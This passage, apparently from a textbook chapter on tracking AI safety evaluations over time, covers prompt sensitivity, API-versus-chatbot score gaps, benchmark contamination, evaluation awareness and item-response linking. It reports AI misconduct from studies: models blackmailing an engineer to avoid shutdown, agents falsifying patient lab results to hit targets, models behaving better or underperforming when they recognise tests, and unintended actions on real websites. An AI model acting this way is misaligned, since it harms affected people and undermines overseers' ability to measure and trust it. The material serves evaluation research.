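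Across 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, both kinds of spread generally shrank with each generation, and larger models varied less than smaller ones. The team could not explain the main exceptions, which were small models around GPT-5.4. The full-size models also became less cautious, with the certainty equivalent rising from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

The team tested four current models with more variations, including 37 rewordings of the prompt and 31 versions with an added sentence, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer.

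| Model | Repeated runs | Rewording | Added sentence | Order of options | Payments shown together or separately | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All figures are in game tokens, and those for rewording and added sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the versions. The paper calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others in one sentence, but the figures show it was the least stable. Changing the order of the options mattered more for Opus 5 than the table suggests, because there were only two orders to compare, and the largest difference among dozens of rewordings would tend to be bigger by chance alone.

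If a tester had shown the payments together in one round and separately in the next, Opus 5's result could have moved by about 1.5 tokens, while the other three models' results would have stayed the same. The change would have looked like a shift in Opus 5's attitude to risk.

Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models have near-zero figures because they calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is phrased. Older models came closer to the average payoff when the prompt made it easier to calculate, by showing all the payments together or asking for reasoning first. Safety questions seldom have a numerical answer, so wording may still affect how new models respond to them.

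The team's more realistic scenarios support this explanation. When a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, changes to the prompt shifted results by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. When the scenario left open whether to maximise a quantity or show restraint, the shifts were 0.15 to 0.24. A stable result can also apply to only one version of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral in bets with an average payoff of $10, but when the average was $10 million, it would accept about 8% less than that to avoid the gamble.

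The OpenAI series and the table of current models do not form one continuous trend. The team ran the OpenAI series without the models' built-in reasoning and with fewer prompt variations, but left the current models on their default reasoning settings.

### Developer interface and consumer product

Researchers usually test models through APIs because it is cheaper and easier to automate, but readers often take the results to describe the chatbot they use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared API and chatbot results for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks covering general ability, social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

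The researchers sent the same prompts to the API and the website within seconds of each other and repeated the whole set five times. They asked each question in a new chat with no memory of earlier chats. They turned off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to search. They scored all the answers with the same procedure.

All seven systems scored lower on the website than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The two GPT versions in the study differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API, so a tester who switched from the API to the website between two rounds could mistake the drop in scores for the effect of testing an older model.

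Individual results differed much more. In the sycophancy test, the model reads two versions of a personal conflict with the moral roles reversed, and it loses points if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse on this test on the website than through the API. Answers on the websites were also slightly less consistent between runs.

The systems' rankings through the API and on the website had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was 0.96 when scores were far apart, as in a knowledge test with results from 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% on the website.

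The team also tried to make the API behave like the website. For five models, they added system prompts that people had published as the chatbots' own, but this reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing how randomly the models chose words had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the reasoning budget had a significant effect in one of eight comparisons.

Part of the gap may come from a difference between models rather than a mode effect. Companies do not reveal exactly which model answers on their websites, so Wang and colleagues could match them only by name and documentation. If a website used a cheaper variant, the model would have changed along with the mode. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how the product behaves, but it matters to someone who wants to use the 3.4 points to convert old API scores into website scores, because the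 company could replace the variant at any time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies make many updates silently, so a model may change even if its name doesn't.

### Chatbots' answers about the midterm elections

A dispute over API testing began just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had hired consultants to put voters' questions to seven chatbots. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

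McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had checked internally and found Claude's API and website answers comparable.

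The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the two routes can give different results, which makes Anthropic's objection plausible. But it can't show which way the difference would go here. The API did better on average in that experiment, which would suggest that Claude's website answers were even less accurate. However, Wang's team had turned off web search, and answers about this year's registration deadlines depend heavily on it. The election answers averaged about ten citations each, so most of the chatbots were evidently searching, but an average over seven chatbots doesn't show whether Claude was.

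Anthropic had run its own test of Claude on midterm questions. Its *election safeguards update* describes more than 600 prompts, on which Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. These rates are compatible with the non-profit's figure of one wrong answer in three, because a model can search and still get a deadline wrong. The best way to settle the dispute would be to publish the non-profit's internal comparison, with each question, both answers and the time each answer was given.

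A similar argument arose in 2024, when Proof News, a journalism organisation, tested several models' answers to election questions through APIs. A Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use Llama 2 that way. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had acknowledged that chatbots might perform differently. It replied, in effect, that voters also encounter these models in other companies' apps, which do use the API. Both points are reasonable, since API tests suit studies of such apps and website tests suit studies of the chatbot.

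Months later, Proof News also tested the consumer chatbots. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that Claude and ChatGPT sometimes gave more accurate answers than their API versions had given in January. For example, when asked where to vote in one postal district, ChatGPT now named a government website instead of an unofficial one. But the models could have changed in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the chatbot instead of the API.

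NPR also ran its own test, which shows that results can depend on how many prompts the tester sends. Reporters posed as New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, some of which mentioned that the user was "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave a list of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter. A test that ended after one question would have recorded five refusals for these voters instead of one. All five chatbots kept declining when the voter was an independent who cared about the cost of living.

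Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve its answers to such requests. Ordinary API requests don't include those instructions, so API tests run before and after the change would not show any improvement. Website tests would show it, but a tester who didn't know about the new instructions could mistake it for a change in the model itself.

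### Tests without live internet access

Developers also change their own test conditions for safety reasons. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

The suspension prevents the same harm from recurring in tests, but it makes later results harder to compare with earlier ones. If Anthropic counts fewer unintended actions on real websites next year, that won't be evidence that Claude has become more careful, because the tests will no longer give it access to those websites. A simulated web could replace the real one, but Claude might behave differently there, especially if it recognised the simulation. Scores on questions that need current information could also fall even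 if Claude is just as capable. For example, an evaluation of midterm questions could still count how often Claude tried to search, but without real search results it could not measure the accuracy of the final answers in the same way.

The usual remedy would be an overlap wave, in which Anthropic would run a few older models on the simulated web and compare their results with those from the same models' earlier tests on the real web. That would be safer than restoring live access for new models, although the real web would have changed since the earlier tests.

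### Developers' own results and outside runs

Companies publish many test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Outsiders then run tests with the same names and often get different results. To measure how much of the difference comes from who ran the test, both parties would need to use the same model version, prompts, settings and judge. None of the studies discussed here made such a comparison.

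The nearest substitute is a comparison between two research groups. Desai and colleagues checked their rankings against those from Stanford's HELM tests on 14 benchmarks that both had used. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of them but only 0.25 on the other four, which required free-text answers that matched a set label exactly. HELM had included worked examples in its prompts and Desai's team had not, so their models more often gave answers in the wrong form. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so without ties each rank correlation could only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The averages are therefore rough, but they show that two teams can get different rankings from a test with the same name.

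Developers can also choose how to score a model's answers. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the average unsafe rate for the same ForbiddenQuestions answers was 12% with JailbreakBench's scoring, 29% with HEx-PHI's, 35% with HarmEval's and 45% with StrongREJECT's. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that rules such as the EU AI Act require evaluations without specifying what makes one valid, which leaves the choice largely to the developer. They suggest that developers commit to a procedure in advance and report the alternatives they considered.

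The choice of benchmark raises the same problem. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias reported for recent commercial releases, yet BBQ's rankings of models are closer to those from tests of reasoning than to those from other tests of bias. A better BBQ score in a new system card may therefore reflect better reasoning. If the developer ran the test through its API, the score also may not apply to the chatbot, where the two GPT models ranked in the opposite order.

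### What a rerun needs

To repeat a test later, someone needs to know the details that changed the results in the experiments above, as well as the benchmark's name and the final score.

| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of the test, and any later adaptation |
| Access | API or consumer product, subscription type, memory and personal settings |
| Prompts | Full text, language, order of options, worked examples, and rules for follow-up questions |
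| Instructions | The system prompt, or a note that the company keeps it secret |
| Tools | Which ones the model could use, and whether the internet was live, simulated or off |
| Settings | Reasoning budget, randomness and length limits |
| Repetition | Number of runs and how the tester combined them |
| Scoring | Judge and version, its instructions and examples, scale, threshold, and treatment of unreadable answers |
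| Answers | Every answer in full, with the judge's decision |

Many published tests omit even the date they were run. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites an audit of 4,766 academic papers that evaluate language models, in which only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Without the date, readers can't tell whether a silent update came before or after the test.

Full answers are the most valuable thing to keep, because a later team can rescore them even if the model is no longer available. The tester should also keep the old judge, or at least record its exact version, since a judge accessed through a company's API can change just as the tested model can. If the answers contain dangerous instructions, the tester can store them privately and let other researchers apply for access.

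A consumer product is harder to document because outsiders cannot see its system prompt or confirm which model is answering. But a tester can send the same questions to the product and to a fixed API version at the same time, and keep both sets of answers. If the product's results later change while the API's stay the same, the cause is probably a change in the product rather than in the questions or the judge.

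## What changes when later models take the same test

With these details recorded, a tester can give a 2026 model the exact test a 2024 model took and use the same judge to score it. The comparison may still mislead because the newer model may have trained on the questions, may detect that it is being tested, or may score so close to the top that the test can't measure further improvement.

### Training on the test's questions

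Benchmark makers usually publish their questions so that others can repeat the test, and developers train models on text from the internet. A model released after a benchmark may therefore have trained on its questions, reworded copies of them, or discussions of the right answers. Developers also sometimes write training examples that resemble a well-known safety test, often to fix problems the test revealed. In each case the test becomes easier for newer models than for older ones, so a safety trend will usually look better than it should.

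In 2025 Anthropic published a test built on fictional dilemmas, in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on cases much like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a task less like the test, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. A good score on this test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the developer trained the model on.

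To detect the problem, testers can write new questions of the same kind, keep them unpublished, and give them to both models. If *N* is the newer model's score and *O* the older one's, then

*familiarity effect = (N − O on published questions) − (N − O on fresh questions)*

Suppose an older model refuses 70% of a benchmark's dangerous requests and its successor refuses 90%. On new requests, the older model still refuses 70%, but the successor refuses 78%. Because the older model scores the same on both sets, they are about equally hard. The successor has therefore improved by 8 points, and the other 12 probably come from its familiarity with the published requests.

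Fresh questions make memorised answers useless, but a developer can also train for the distribution the questions come from, meaning the method for producing more of them. *Design*, another chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, distinguishes this distribution from a particular set of questions. Fine-tuning a model on reworded benchmark questions can raise its score on unseen questions from the same benchmark, with little gain on related benchmarks. Likewise, a new blackmail scenario in the old style might well have missed what Anthropic's separate audits found.

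### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In all three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Some of Anthropic's rise may come from model size rather than release date, because its series runs from the small Haiku 4.5 to the large Opus 4.6.

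A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in its written reasoning in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. But in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a preview of the later Opus 4.5 mentioned testing slightly less often than Sonnet 4.5, although both could recognise tests when asked.

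A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that they could distinguish tests from ordinary chats using the internal activity of six open models, with a figure above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model had recognized a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the translations showed signs of recognition in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned a test. They showed such signs on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Anthropic warns that the translations can be wrong, so the contrast with real use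 is more informative than the exact percentages.

Recognising a test affects a safety trend only as far as it changes a model's behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom of the interpretability company Goodfire studied this effect with the UK AI Security Institute in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026). According to the summary in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, models mentioned a possible test in about 3–6% of runs and refused harmful requests 3–18 percentage points more often in those runs. The effect on the overall refusal rate is the share of such runs multiplied by the difference in refusals, so it is at most about 0.06 × 18, or 1.1 percentage points.

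The share nearly doubled between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. A rise from 3% to 6% would add at most half a point to the trend. Unspoken recognition could add nearly 3 points if it affected 16% of runs and had the same 18-point effect, but that effect is an assumption.

Even the 3–18 points may be too high, because blatantly harmful requests both look like tests and are easy to refuse. *Tracing eval awareness emergence* therefore compares runs of the same prompt with and without a mention of testing. The gap in refusals varied widely over training and seemed to grow during reinforcement learning.

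Researchers disagree about whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. An experiment that Anthropic ran on Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suggests that it does. When the company suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of runs, although suppressing those features may have disrupted other things too. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned testing so often.

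Models usually look safer when they recognise that they are being tested, so if newer models recognise more tests, the safety trend will look better than it is. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), telling models that they were under evaluation made them distort information less and take fewer risky shortcuts. It also made them underperform slightly more on tasks where they should have done their best. In a test of dangerous abilities, this underperformance would make a newer model look less capable than it is.

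Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences. The effect also depends on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when it described a request as a test of its capabilities than when it described it as a test of its safety. A newer model that recognises more tests could therefore look more dangerous if it takes them for capability tests.

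### Scores at the ceiling

In the Rasch model, an improvement of one unit raises the chance of a safe answer from 50% to 73% if a model starts level with the question's difficulty, but only from 95% to 98% if it starts three units above it. Declines shrink in the same way, so near the top of a scale a trend looks flatter than it should in both directions. (If a test counts violations, the same thing happens near zero.)

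*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) offers a quick check that divides the spread of scores on an older benchmark by the spread on a newer one. It treats a ratio below 0.2 as a sign that the older benchmark is losing its ability to separate models. If models score between 94 and 98 on the old one and between 40 and 80 on the new one, the ratio is 4/40, or 0.1. For safety tests, a low ratio is only a reason to suspect this problem, since the models might be about equally safe on what the older test covers. Harder questions on the same subject would show whether differences remain.

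### Nine pairs of models on the same 40 scenarios

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents break rules to reach a target. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent works with files and commands on an isolated computer system. In one, it has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or falsify the other patients' lab results. Each scenario comes in two versions, one that demands the target and one that only presents it as desirable, which gives 80 runs per model. Four AI judges score each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median of 3 or more counts as a violation.

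The team ran nine models released in 2025 and a successor to each on the same scenarios.

| Family | Versions | Violations, older | Violations, newer | Change in points (95% interval) | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) | 1.56 to 2.56 |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) | 0.39 to 0.71 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) | 1.76 to 1.67 |
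| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) | 1.47 to 1.34 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) | 0.07 to 0.01 |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) | 1.96 to 0.92 |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) | 1.68 to 1.37 |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) | 1.49 to 1.18 |
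| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) | 2.35 to 1.82 |

Violations fell in five pairs and rose in four, and the average over all nine barely changed, from 31.5% to 32.8%. Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly different from zero. With nine comparisons, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant by luck alone. Grok's increase is much too large to be explained by luck, but a rough calculation puts GPT's on the borderline of significance after adjusting for nine comparisons. The four increases also look less worrying alongside the severity scores, which fell slightly for Kimi and the smaller Qwen.

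The judging differed slightly within each pair. The team excluded each judge's verdicts on its own runs, so GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had three judges while their predecessors had four. Including the excluded verdicts would reduce the two increases to about 11 and 19 points.

The older version of Claude Opus was already near the end of the scale, with a single violation, so the test could record an improvement of at most 1.3 points. Zero failures in 40 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 8.8% in similar scenarios, the upper limit of the 95% interval (1 − 0.025^(1/40)). Bringing that limit below 1% would take nearly 370 scenarios without a failure. The test can still detect a serious decline in the next Claude model, but almost no improvement.

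The two large increases may mean that the newer models are less safe, but they could also result from the team publishing its test material. The scenarios have been public since December 2025, before most of the newer models came out. If developers trained on them, the newer models should mostly look safer than they are. That could explain some of the falls, though none of them is clear of chance, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of 23 points. The team also published transcripts of agents cheating, which could teach a model to cheat if they ended up in its training data by accident.

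Test recognition is harder to dismiss, because the study did not measure it. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research gave several models a different set of fictional dilemmas. Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, and GLM 5.1 did so in 39%. Both are among the newer models in the nine pairs. If recognition makes models behave better, the falls in the table are too large and the rises too small. But Grok 4.20 may have taken the scenarios for a test of whether it could reach the target, and cheated because nothing real was at stake.

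Small differences in how a model interprets a situation can affect its test results. In two scenarios, the agents ran almost the same statistical checks on experimental data. They committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5% when preparing an application to renew a research grant.

The comparison shows that Grok 4.20 breaks more rules than Grok 4.1 in these scenarios, and probably that GPT-5.5 breaks more than GPT-5.1. Li, Fung and colleagues claim only this, and they say the benchmark cannot estimate how often such incidents happen in real use.

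### Three OpenAI models and their users' impressions

In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, and thousands of users protested that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested that claim with 14 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship, each containing ten user messages. Three models went through every conversation five times, giving 2,100 answers in total, and an AI judge scored each answer out of 10.

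| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger and somewhat more willing to give advice best left to a professional. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users mistook this shift for a loss of warmth.

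A ceiling effect could also have hidden a real difference in empathy. All three models had a median score of 9, which leaves a judge little room to score an outstanding reply above a good one. By a rough calculation, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini is 0.1 points, give or take 0.23, so the study had enough data to detect a modest loss of empathy if the judge's scores had reflected it.

The ceiling also hides part of the change in crisis detection. In many conversations every model starts with a 10 because there is no crisis yet to detect, and these turns narrow the gap between the models' averages. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who self-harms, GPT-4o's score dropped to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o still averaged 6.76 for that conversation, and across all 14 conversations the two models' averages differed by only 0.8 points.

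There are other reasons to be cautious about the users' complaint. The protesters knew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but the study used the API. ChatGPT had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, not the smaller GPT-5-mini. The judge is a product of the first author's company, and Keeman and Keeman had not yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians.

If GPT-5-mini recognised the scripted distress as a test, it may have detected signs of crisis more readily than it would with a real user, so the measured gain could overstate the real improvement. The decline in the safety of its advice is harder to explain this way, because recognising a test should make a model's advice more careful.

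### Checking with fresh scenarios

Either team could test its result with new, unpublished versions of its scenarios. For example, a clinical trial short of patients could become a factory short of passed inspections, with the same temptation to falsify records. If Grok's violations again rose by about 20 points, leaked scenarios could not be the reason. If Gemini's 12-point fall disappeared, its improvement was probably confined to the published set. Li, Fung and colleagues put the API cost of running all their models at $1,500 to $2,500, so most of the expense would be in writing good scenarios.

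Forty new scenarios would be too few for firm conclusions about one pair. The change for Grok has a standard error of about 6 points. If the change on the new set had a similar standard error, the difference between the two changes would have a standard error of √(6² + 6²), or 8.5 points, and only a familiarity effect above about 17 points could be distinguished from chance. With 400 new scenarios, the tester could ignore the published set and report the change on the new one, with a margin of about 4 points either way.

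A new test can only compare an older model with a later one if both take it, and companies withdraw old models. Testers should therefore write a reserve of scenarios early, run today's models on them, and keep both the scenarios and the answers private until the later models are released. Running a scenario through a company's API gives that company a copy, so a cautious tester would treat the scenario as public from then on.

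Published scores also reveal information about a secret test. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an algorithm that limits this by publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the best one so far. That suits a leaderboard for ability, but it would hide the declines that a safety trend is meant to show.

Writing new scenarios in the old style doesn't make the test harder to recognize, because they look just as artificial as the originals. More realistic scenarios may help. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence*, OLMo mentioned testing least often on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic and detailed prompts. Testers could also use the method from *EvalDetectBench* to have models rate how test-like each scenario looks, then compare how much violations changed from the older model to the newer one in the most and least test-like scenarios. If the newer model behaves better only in scenarios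 that look like tests, the improvement probably won't carry over to real use.

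## Linking scores from old and new versions of a test

Testers who replace leaked or outdated questions can't directly compare raw scores from the old and new versions, because the new questions may be easier or harder. Linking converts both sets of scores to one scale. To be linked, the two versions must share something, such as some of the questions, some of the models tested or, in assessments of companies, some of the evidence.

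### How anchor items work

Suppose a team gave a safety test to a group of AI models in 2024 and a revised test to a group of newer ones in 2026. Three questions, the anchor items, appear in both versions. The team uses the Rasch model, in which an AI model passes a question half the time if its level of safety equals the question's difficulty. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all the AI models within a group are equally safe.

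The scale has no natural zero, so each year the team sets zero at the level of the models it is testing. Both groups therefore start at 0, and no trend is visible yet. The team calculates each anchor's difficulty from its pass rate. A question that the group passes 38% of the time lies 0.5 units above the group's level, and one that it passes 62% of the time lies 0.5 units below.

| Anchor | 2024 pass rate | 2024 difficulty | 2026 pass rate | 2026 difficulty | 2026 pass rate if C leaked | 2026 difficulty if C leaked |
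|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | −0.5 | 82% | −1.5 | 82% | −1.5 |
| B | 38% | 0.5 | 62% | −0.5 | 62% | −0.5 |
| C | 18% | 1.5 | 38% | 0.5 | 82% | −1.5 |
| **Average** | | **0.5** | | **−0.5** | | **−1.17** |

Without a leak, each anchor is 1 unit easier for the newer models than it was for the older ones. The team assumes that the questions themselves have not changed, so it concludes that the newer models are 1 unit safer:

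*trend = average anchor difficulty in 2024 − average anchor difficulty in 2026 = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1*

Adding 1 to every level and difficulty from 2026 converts them to the 2024 scale. A new question with a difficulty of 1.2 in 2026 has a difficulty of 2.2 on the old scale, so the team can add harder questions without breaking the series. (If questions also differ in discrimination, the team needs a multiplier as well, because the size of the unit can change along with the zero.)

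Now suppose question C leaked into the newer models' training data, so they pass it 82% of the time instead of 38%. The estimated trend becomes 0.5 + 1.17 = 1.67 units, two-thirds more than the real improvement. The team would expect the newer models to pass 84% of the time on a question the older models passed half the time, when the true figure is 73%.

If a leak makes one of *K* anchors easier by *L* units, the trend is too high by *L/K*. The leak here made one anchor 2 units easier. With 20 anchors instead of three, it would have raised the trend by only 0.1 units.

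The team can look for leaks by comparing the anchors with each other. A and B became easier by 1 unit and C by 3, so C stands out. Taking the median shift instead of the average would give the right answer, 1. The link error also reflects the spread of the shifts. Here it is about 1.15/√3, or 0.67 units, which is large enough to warn readers that the trend is uncertain. But if B had leaked as well, the shifts would be 1, 3 and 3, and A would look faulty even though it was the only anchor that hadn't leaked. If all three had leaked equally, every shift would be 3 units, and the team would report a trend of 3 with no sign of a leak.

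Anchors cost little to run, but the team has to keep them secret for years while using them in every round. Even then, the team can't use them to distinguish an improvement in the models from anything else that makes all the anchors easier at once, such as a more lenient judge.

### An item response model of eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fits models of this kind to safety tests. The researchers collected answers from up to 192 language models to 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination, and each language model's level, separately for each benchmark.

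A single safety scale described the results poorly. One common factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' levels across the benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. The team named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but cautioned that these names only summarise which benchmarks go together. Their statistical criteria ruled out a single factor but differed on whether there were two or three.

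Anchors can link two tests only if both measure the same thing. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and they ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. A tester who gradually replaced SORRY-Bench questions with OR-Bench-Hard questions would therefore be linking two scales that tend to rank models in opposite orders.

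The team also looked for short tests that could replace the full ones. They estimated the questions' properties from three-quarters of the models and tried the short tests on the rest. Three fixed tests of 25 questions each, less than 2% of the suite, ranked the held-out models in nearly the same order as the full data did, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm.

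Adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the model's previous answers, needed even fewer questions. With about ten, they estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random questions did. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

Short tests are easy to repeat often, but a leaked question distorts the score more in a test of ten questions than in a test of 500. Developers could also work out which few questions matter most and train on those. Testers worried about this could draw 50 questions at random each time, with little or no loss of accuracy on most of these benchmarks.

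An auditor can detect that a company has changed the model behind an unchanged name by estimating the model's level repeatedly. The auditor gives the model 40 questions and checks whether its level has moved further from the earlier estimate than would be expected by chance on a test of that length. A 40-question test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs among 134 models on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had almost the same levels but still differed on a median of 1,052 individual questions, so an auditor who has kept the old answers can compare them with the new ones question by question.

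Using that second method, the team found that one model's results on TruthfulQA differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed even though its name had not. That conclusion depends on this model's low baseline, because repeated runs of the same model typically disagreed on 25% of TruthfulQA questions, where small differences in an answer can change the automatic score.

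Detecting a shift doesn't show what caused it. A company might have replaced the model, rewritten its system prompt or changed the software that runs it, or the model might have begun to recognise the test. The 40-question check also flagged 84% of runs in which the team had instructed an unchanged model to be as cautious as possible because it was being evaluated.

All of these uses assume that a question has the same difficulty and discrimination for every model, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* checked part of this by splitting the models at random into two halves. The 25 most discriminating HarmBench questions in one half kept 76% of their estimated discrimination in the other, compared with 68% for AdvBench. But random halves mix old and new models, so the check can't show whether a question works the same way for both. The team say in their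 summary of the paper that future models will need their own calibration.

### Joining whole benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index links entire benchmarks instead of single questions. It measures ability rather than safety, but ability benchmarks also get replaced over time. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark can cover a long trend.

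Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an S-shaped curve like the one for single questions, but with a benchmark's average score in place of a pass rate. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The method estimates all of these together from a large table of scores with many empty cells.

Models tested on both the old and new benchmarks link the two sets of scores. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the older and 27% on the newer. Its capability is then 10 points above the older benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the newer one's, so the newer benchmark is 20 points harder. A later model that scores 50% on the newer benchmark is 20 points more capable than an early model that scored 50% on the older one, even though the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

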